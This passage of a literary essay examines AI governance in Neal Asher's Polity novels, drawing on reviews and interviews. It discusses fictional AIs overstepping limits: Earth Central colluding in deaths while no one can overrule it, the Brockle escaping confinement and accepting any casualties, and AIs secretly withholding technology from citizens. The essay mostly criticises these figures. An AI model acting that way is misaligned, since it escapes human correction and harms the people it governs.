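Some readers find the ending unconvincing. Miki complains on Goodreads of "inadequately justified motivations", and Grimwood senses a villain at the end settling back with his white cat. Earth Central was intelligent enough that it should have seen the objections above, so either it had better reasons than the one it gave or it had stopped looking for objections. The second explanation is easy to believe, because nobody had been able to overrule Earth Central for two centuries.

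### The killing and the succession

Cormac kills Earth Central without a trial, as he killed Angelina Pelter. He had no clear alternative, because the Polity has no court above Earth Central. TV Tropes describes the Polity as a democracy only for a few ruling AIs, who vote only when Earth Central chooses to let them. A complaint would have gone to Earth Central itself or to colleagues who might have been involved. Earth Central had also colluded in enough deaths to make leaving it in power very dangerous. As a way of stopping it, the killing is easier to justify than most of what Cormac has done on its orders.

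The punishment is a weak way of governing afterwards, because Earth Central's successor comes from the mind that committed the crime and may well share its opinion of humanity. But the successor now has a reason to fear Cormac, who has in effect become the emergency switch that the builders of the *Jack Ketch* left out. His threat is presumably credible because he can step through underspace, so locks and distance offer little protection from him.

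A switch of this kind works only if someone knows when to use it. Cormac began to doubt the AIs in *Polity Agent* but found the answer only at the end of *Line War*, after whole populations had died. A successor tempted to try something similar would know which clues gave its predecessor away. It would also have good reason to look for a defence against Cormac or to get rid of him. He can't watch every planetary AI, and the threat ends if he dies or loses his ability.

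Nobody oversees Cormac either. He alone decided that Earth Central was guilty and what the penalty should be, and he alone will decide what counts as going out of bounds next time. He was right about Earth Central, but the Polity's citizens have no more control over him than they had over it. They may not even know what happened. One LibraryThing reviewer says people almost lost much more than they would ever know because the AIs were passive. There is little in the story about how the public might have judged the affair. Healey (2008), in *Line War by Neal Asher*, found the social background of the Polity's worlds "almost non-existent".

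Cormac had a practical reason to leave AI government in place. AIs run the runcibles, the warships and most of the planets, and removing them all at the end of a war would probably have killed more people than Earth Central did. But he could have kept the AIs working and still told the public why they had a new ruler, or demanded that the new ruler answer to someone besides himself.

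## Later novels and Asher's own view of AI rule, 2009 to 2026

Cormac changed the Polity's ruler but not its form of government. In the Transformation trilogy (2015 to 2017), Asher turned to an earlier wrong the Polity had done to its own soldiers during the war with the prador.

The prador attacked as soon as they met the Polity. Their ships were heavily armoured, and the Polity, which travelled mostly by runcible, had too few that could fight them. It retreated steadily and lost billions of people. AI saved it in the end, because the Polity built enormous factory stations that turned out warships and the minds to run them, while the prador, who abhor AI, did without it. TV Tropes puts the losses at one ship with a crew of 3,000 every 42 seconds, which would come to about six million people a day.

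### Penny Royal and its orders

One of these stations, Room 101, shares its name with the torture chamber in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The station built Penny Royal, the AI of a destroyer. Phil, a reader on the Goodreads page for *Infinity Engine*, says that one of Penny Royal's first acts was to slip behind enemy lines and kill about 8,000 Polity soldiers on a planet the prador were overrunning. One of those soldiers, Thorvald Spear, saw the ship coming and thought it was a rescue. A century after the war, he wakes in a new body with his recorded mind restored and sets out to destroy Penny Royal.

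Asher writes that Penny Royal, whose massacre at first looks like a machine going mad, was "driven insane by orders no soldier should be forced to obey", but he doesn't name whoever gave them. Philipp Michel, also on Goodreads, reads the ending as a story about leaders who make decisions "safely at the rear" and treat the people at the front as disposable. Phil thinks the trilogy is about whether it is just to sacrifice soldiers for an objective. The likeliest reading is that somebody in command decided to sacrifice the 8,000 for a military purpose and used Penny Royal to do it. At the rate of loss given above, 8,000 people died in less than two minutes of the war, and a commander who thought in those terms could have considered the sacrifice worthwhile.

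A second explanation for the madness is that Penny Royal's crystal mind was faulty, as the Goodreads reviewer Seregil of Rhiminee says. *Hardboiled, fast-paced, mind-bending fun*, The Register's review of the first book, says the Polity rushed a number of AI minds out of the factory "with more than a few screws loose". If the fault caused the massacre, the commanders look less guilty of murder and more guilty of recklessness, since somebody still put a defective mind in charge of a warship. Both explanations may be true, because a damaged mind would presumably cope worse with a terrible order. Either way, a good part of the blame belongs to the people and AIs who ran the war.

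How much of the blame belongs to Penny Royal depends on whether it could have refused. Klurhammon's AI ignored Earth Central's instruction to flee, but Asher's phrase "forced to obey" suggests that Penny Royal could not disobey. In SFFWorld's *Neal Asher Interview* (2015), Asher recalls a joke from the Cormac books in which a character tells a robot that it isn't supposed to harm humans, and the robot asks where he got such a strange idea. If the joke holds for AIs generally, they have no built-in rule against killing people, and only Penny Royal's own horror would have worked against its compulsion to obey. Tim Hicks, on Goodreads, sees what might happen if people gave AIs emotions as one of the trilogy's themes. It would be very cruel to build a mind that could feel what it was doing but could not stop.

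However, the orders excuse only the massacre. Penny Royal left the Polity afterwards and went into business granting wishes. It turned its customers into what they had asked to be, with grotesque results. Nobody ordered it to transform Isobel Satomi, one of these victims, whom Spear hires to lead him to Penny Royal.

By the third book Penny Royal seems to want judgment. It gives Spear access to the stored personalities of the people it has murdered, so he has their memories as well as his own. According to Michel, it then leaves Spear to execute it or forgive it. No other AI in the series offers its victims as much, but the trial is odd because Penny Royal has chosen its own judge, arranged for somebody to find him, edited his memories and selected the evidence. Publishers Weekly's *Infinity Engine* review quotes Spear describing himself as "the judgment the AI had created for itself." Michel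 Meijer, another Goodreads reader, complains that the characters learn things only because Penny Royal wants them to, a criticism of the storytelling that applies equally well to the verdict.

Earth Central isn't held to account for the deaths of those 8,000 soldiers. It ruled the Polity throughout the war, so it was responsible for the chain of command that disposed of them, even if it never heard of them. TV Tropes places the trilogy after the Cormac novels, so by Spear's time Cormac has already killed the wartime Earth Central for a different crime. Its successor used to be part of the same mind and could presumably say who gave the order. As the reviewers describe the ending, though, Spear has to decide only about Penny Royal.

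### The Brockle

The Brockle is a forensic AI whose job is to deal with the Polity's criminals. Asher, who had first used it in a short story, described it to SFFWorld as a Polity interrogator. Its body is a swarm of worm-like units that can combine into the shape of a man. Michel quotes its greeting to a new arrival aboard the *Tyburn*, a prison ship that shares its name with London's old place of public hanging: "I am the Brockle and I am here to execute sentence on you."

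It is a criminal itself. Pan Macmillan's *Infinity Engine* page says that it has escaped from confinement, and Seregil of Rhiminee adds that it has already killed "nominally innocent" people. The Polity seems to have locked up an AI it didn't trust to go free, but in a place where it could go on punishing other prisoners.

The Brockle escapes because it has decided that Penny Royal threatens the Polity. It hijacks a warship and rebuilds itself to be stronger. As Pavlo Tverdokhlib puts it on Goodreads, it accepts any casualties as long as Penny Royal's plans fail. Its reasoning resembles that of the Earth Central that Cormac killed. The Brockle is right that Penny Royal is dangerous, but it wrongly treats that danger as justifying anything it does.

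SelfAwarePatterns allows that some of the Polity's AIs "can be pretty bad apples". That is partly fair, and the Polity did at least confine one of them. But Penny Royal was built on a rushed production line and received a monstrous order from its chain of command, and the Brockle's job gave it access to helpless people. Another AI in either position might also have turned out badly.

Asher told SFFWorld that after the war the AIs decided to make war drones less independent. He admitted that he had invented this to explain an inconsistency, because he had already given the Cormac novels simple drones and then filled *The Skinner* with complex, lifelike ones from an earlier date. Still, it means the Polity's rulers can choose how independent their troops are. A less independent drone is less likely to go rogue, and also less likely to refuse an order like the one given to Penny Royal.

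### An army for the prador war

*War Bodies* (2023) returns to the later part of the same war, and to soldiers who can't refuse. The Cyberats of Founder's World, a planet long cut off from the rest of humanity, are hostile to AI and replace as much of their bodies as possible with machinery. Their rulers, the Old Guard, turn out to care more about staying in power than about Cyberat beliefs. Polity AIs have rediscovered the planet. Letson explains that they intend to undermine the Old Guard as part of a plan to send an army of Cyberats against the prador occupying another human world, Yannetholm.

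A young man named Piper is to lead this army. His father has secretly built experimental devices into Piper's bones. As Piper learns to use them, he becomes a brilliant strategist and gains complete control over his troops' behaviour and loyalty.

The AIs have a strong case here. The prador enslave and eat people, and the humans on Yannetholm need somebody to drive the prador out. The Old Guard is a bad government and no great loss to the Cyberats. But the Polity wants it gone because the Polity needs soldiers, and the Cyberats end up fighting for the kind of minds they despise. It's hard to say whether the Polity would have bothered with Founder's World in peacetime. On Masada it waited for a vote, though it secretly helped the rebels win one.

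Piper's control over his troops is worse, because a soldier whose commander decides what he is loyal to can't resent the war or desert, as a conscript can. His willingness to fight isn't evidence that he agreed to. Asher doesn't hide this. Letson describes long conversations about the ethics of military leadership, in which Piper has to weigh the lives and autonomy of his troops against benefits that may be distant and uncertain. The AIs and agents who guide him have to weigh the same things, and they are deciding for people who rejected their kind of rule.

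### Asher and Banks

When Letson first read the Polity novels, he thought Asher was working with the same materials as Banks. Both writers invented an interstellar civilisation without shortages, where AIs govern for the benefit of people whom technology has freed from most bodily limits. In both, someone has to deal with the dangers of the galaxy outside. But Letson finds Asher's universe much darker than Banks's, with more predators and more depravity, and he thinks its AIs need their ruthlessness and "moral flexibility" to cope, especially in a war of survival.

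This explains *War Bodies* well, since a government that refused every ugly choice would probably lose to an enemy like the prador. It explains the Cormac novels less well, because there Earth Central helped cause the emergency. Asher also designed the prador threat that leads some readers to accept the Polity's methods, and an author can make ruthlessness look necessary by inventing terrible enough enemies. Still, some enemies in history have been bad enough to raise the question of whether ruthlessness was necessary.

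### *The Human* and *Dark Diamond*

In the Rise of the Jain trilogy, set about two centuries after the war, Orlandine has the most dangerous job in the region. She is a haiman who started out human and once committed murder to keep a piece of Jain technology. She now guards a disc of dust and gas around a star, where a great deal of the technology has lain for millions of years. Polity and prador fleets watch her and each other, since neither side can let the other have the technology. *Russell Letson Reviews The Human by Neal Asher* describes how swarms of it break out in the last book (2020) and threaten to overwhelm her defences. The prador king sends a force to help, and Earth Central itself eventually arrives.

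A person can hold great power in the Polity, but Orlandine has to keep adding to her mind to do the job. Letson says her original human outlook shrinks to a tiny, almost forgotten part of her. Piper is also becoming superhuman, even by the Polity's standards. If this is how people get a share in important decisions, it doesn't help ordinary citizens much, and those who do get a share may lose most of their original selves.

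*Dark Diamond* (2025) begins with Captain Blite, whom Penny Royal dragged along through the Transformation trilogy. According to BingeBooks' synopsis, he owns a device that reverses time to a moment before his death whenever he dies. Each escape also gives off a flash that reveals possible futures. Polity agents and the prador both hunt him for this power.

It is easy to see why a government would worry about a private citizen carrying such a thing. The Polity already keeps some technology from the public. Asher told SFFWorld that the inventions Penny Royal uses are missing from novels set later because the AIs have banned them and kept them secret. This was another repair to the continuity, and it is revealing that it came so naturally. The AIs decide what people may know about, and people can't object to a decision they don't know has been made. Foreknowledge would be even more useful to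 a ruler than secrecy, because the ruler could see opposition coming.

### What Asher has said

Asher's own remarks are friendlier to AI rule than his fiction is. In the Barnes & Noble interview, from around the publication of *Dark Intelligence* in 2015, he called the Polity a much more optimistic setting than his Owner trilogy, a separate series about a near-future dictatorship. Asked which of his inventions frightened him most, he said that most were unlikely in his lifetime, but that the Owner books' technology "to utterly control the populace", in the hands of an authoritarian government, was closer to reality.

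In July 2018, Asher told WIRED that life inside the Polity is "pretty much utopian" (*The Polity is libertarian space opera done right*). He sets the stories at its edges because stories need conflict and there isn't much in the middle. He also said he had no interest in sending a message and "just wrote it as I saw it".

In answers from February 2020, Asher again called the Polity books utopian, because nobody in them lacks resources, medicine has cured human ills and people can potentially live for ever. He added that the AIs in charge are benevolent and don't have the drives of human politicians, who chase power and money because evolution made them that way. He also described the dystopia of the Owner books as a state that controls every detail of how people live, including how they think.

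Asher still had a low opinion of politicians in 2023. Reviewing the story collection *Lockdown Tales II*, Letson (2023) was struck by how much Asher reveals about himself, including some of his politics, and mentions a grumpy comment about lockdowns and politicians early in the introduction.

The evolutionary argument is the most interesting of these statements because it would apply outside the novels too. A mind that did not evolve to compete for status might well govern without vanity or greed, but that would remove only one of several causes of bad government. In the *Brass Man* epigraph, the AIs grow rich and hire armies on their way to power, so they can evidently pursue wealth and power when these are useful to them. The Brockle also pursues power, because it wants to save the Polity. A mind can also get bad motives from whoever builds it, as the wartime factories showed.

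The novels are also in some tension with what Asher said in 2015. The Polity's AIs have the technology he feared, judging by Cormac's missing memories and Blegg's apparently false past. The difference between Asher's utopia and his dystopia therefore depends largely on who controls that technology and what they want.

In these remarks Asher neither predicts that AIs will take over nor proposes that they should. TV Tropes goes further, and says he repeatedly expresses the opinion that an AI dictatorship is better than anything run by humans. One of its examples is the fate of two worlds, the only ones it lists as having resigned from the Polity. The first became a religious dictatorship, attacked a Polity city with an antimatter weapon and was destroyed in return. The second came back eighty years later as a world of tribal primitives. Asher chose those outcomes, so they are fair evidence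 of how he sees human government, though poor evidence of how such worlds would really fare. He may well have had no message in mind, but with "as I saw it" he admits to a point of view.

### How libertarian is the Polity?

Libertarians generally want a state that protects people from force and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. WIRED called the Polity a libertarian utopia on the grounds that it has abolished all paternalistic laws and that the free market "reigns supreme". It contrasted the Polity with the progressive futures of *Star Trek* and the Culture.

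Much of daily life fits the description, including people's freedom to remake their bodies. Some people grow so bored after centuries that they take foolish risks, and nobody seems to stop them. TV Tropes says that citizens may even arm rebels on foreign worlds, provided the weapons aren't military grade.

"All" is too strong, though. According to TV Tropes, the authorities are supposed to make people disconnect their gridlinks after a few years, because the link is addictive and weakens their hold on the outside world. That rule is paternalistic, and Cormac's loss of feeling suggests it is sensible. The secret technology, the threat to fine the whole population of Cheyne III, and the killing of suspects without trial are also hard to reconcile with libertarian principles.

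Polity citizens can't remove their rulers, but libertarians might object to this less than one would expect. Many care more about how much a government interferes than about who runs it, and a majority can vote to interfere a great deal. They might prefer a ruler that wanted nothing from people to an elected parliament. But they also want firm limits on government, and Earth Central has none, so Polity citizens are free only as long as the AIs prefer them to be.

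Libertarians also tend to rely on being able to leave as a safeguard. Whole worlds can apparently leave the Polity, since two did. Leaving is harder for one person who dislikes the AIs and whose neighbours are happy with them. He could move beyond the Line, but he would lose the Polity's protection and probably the medicine that was keeping him alive.
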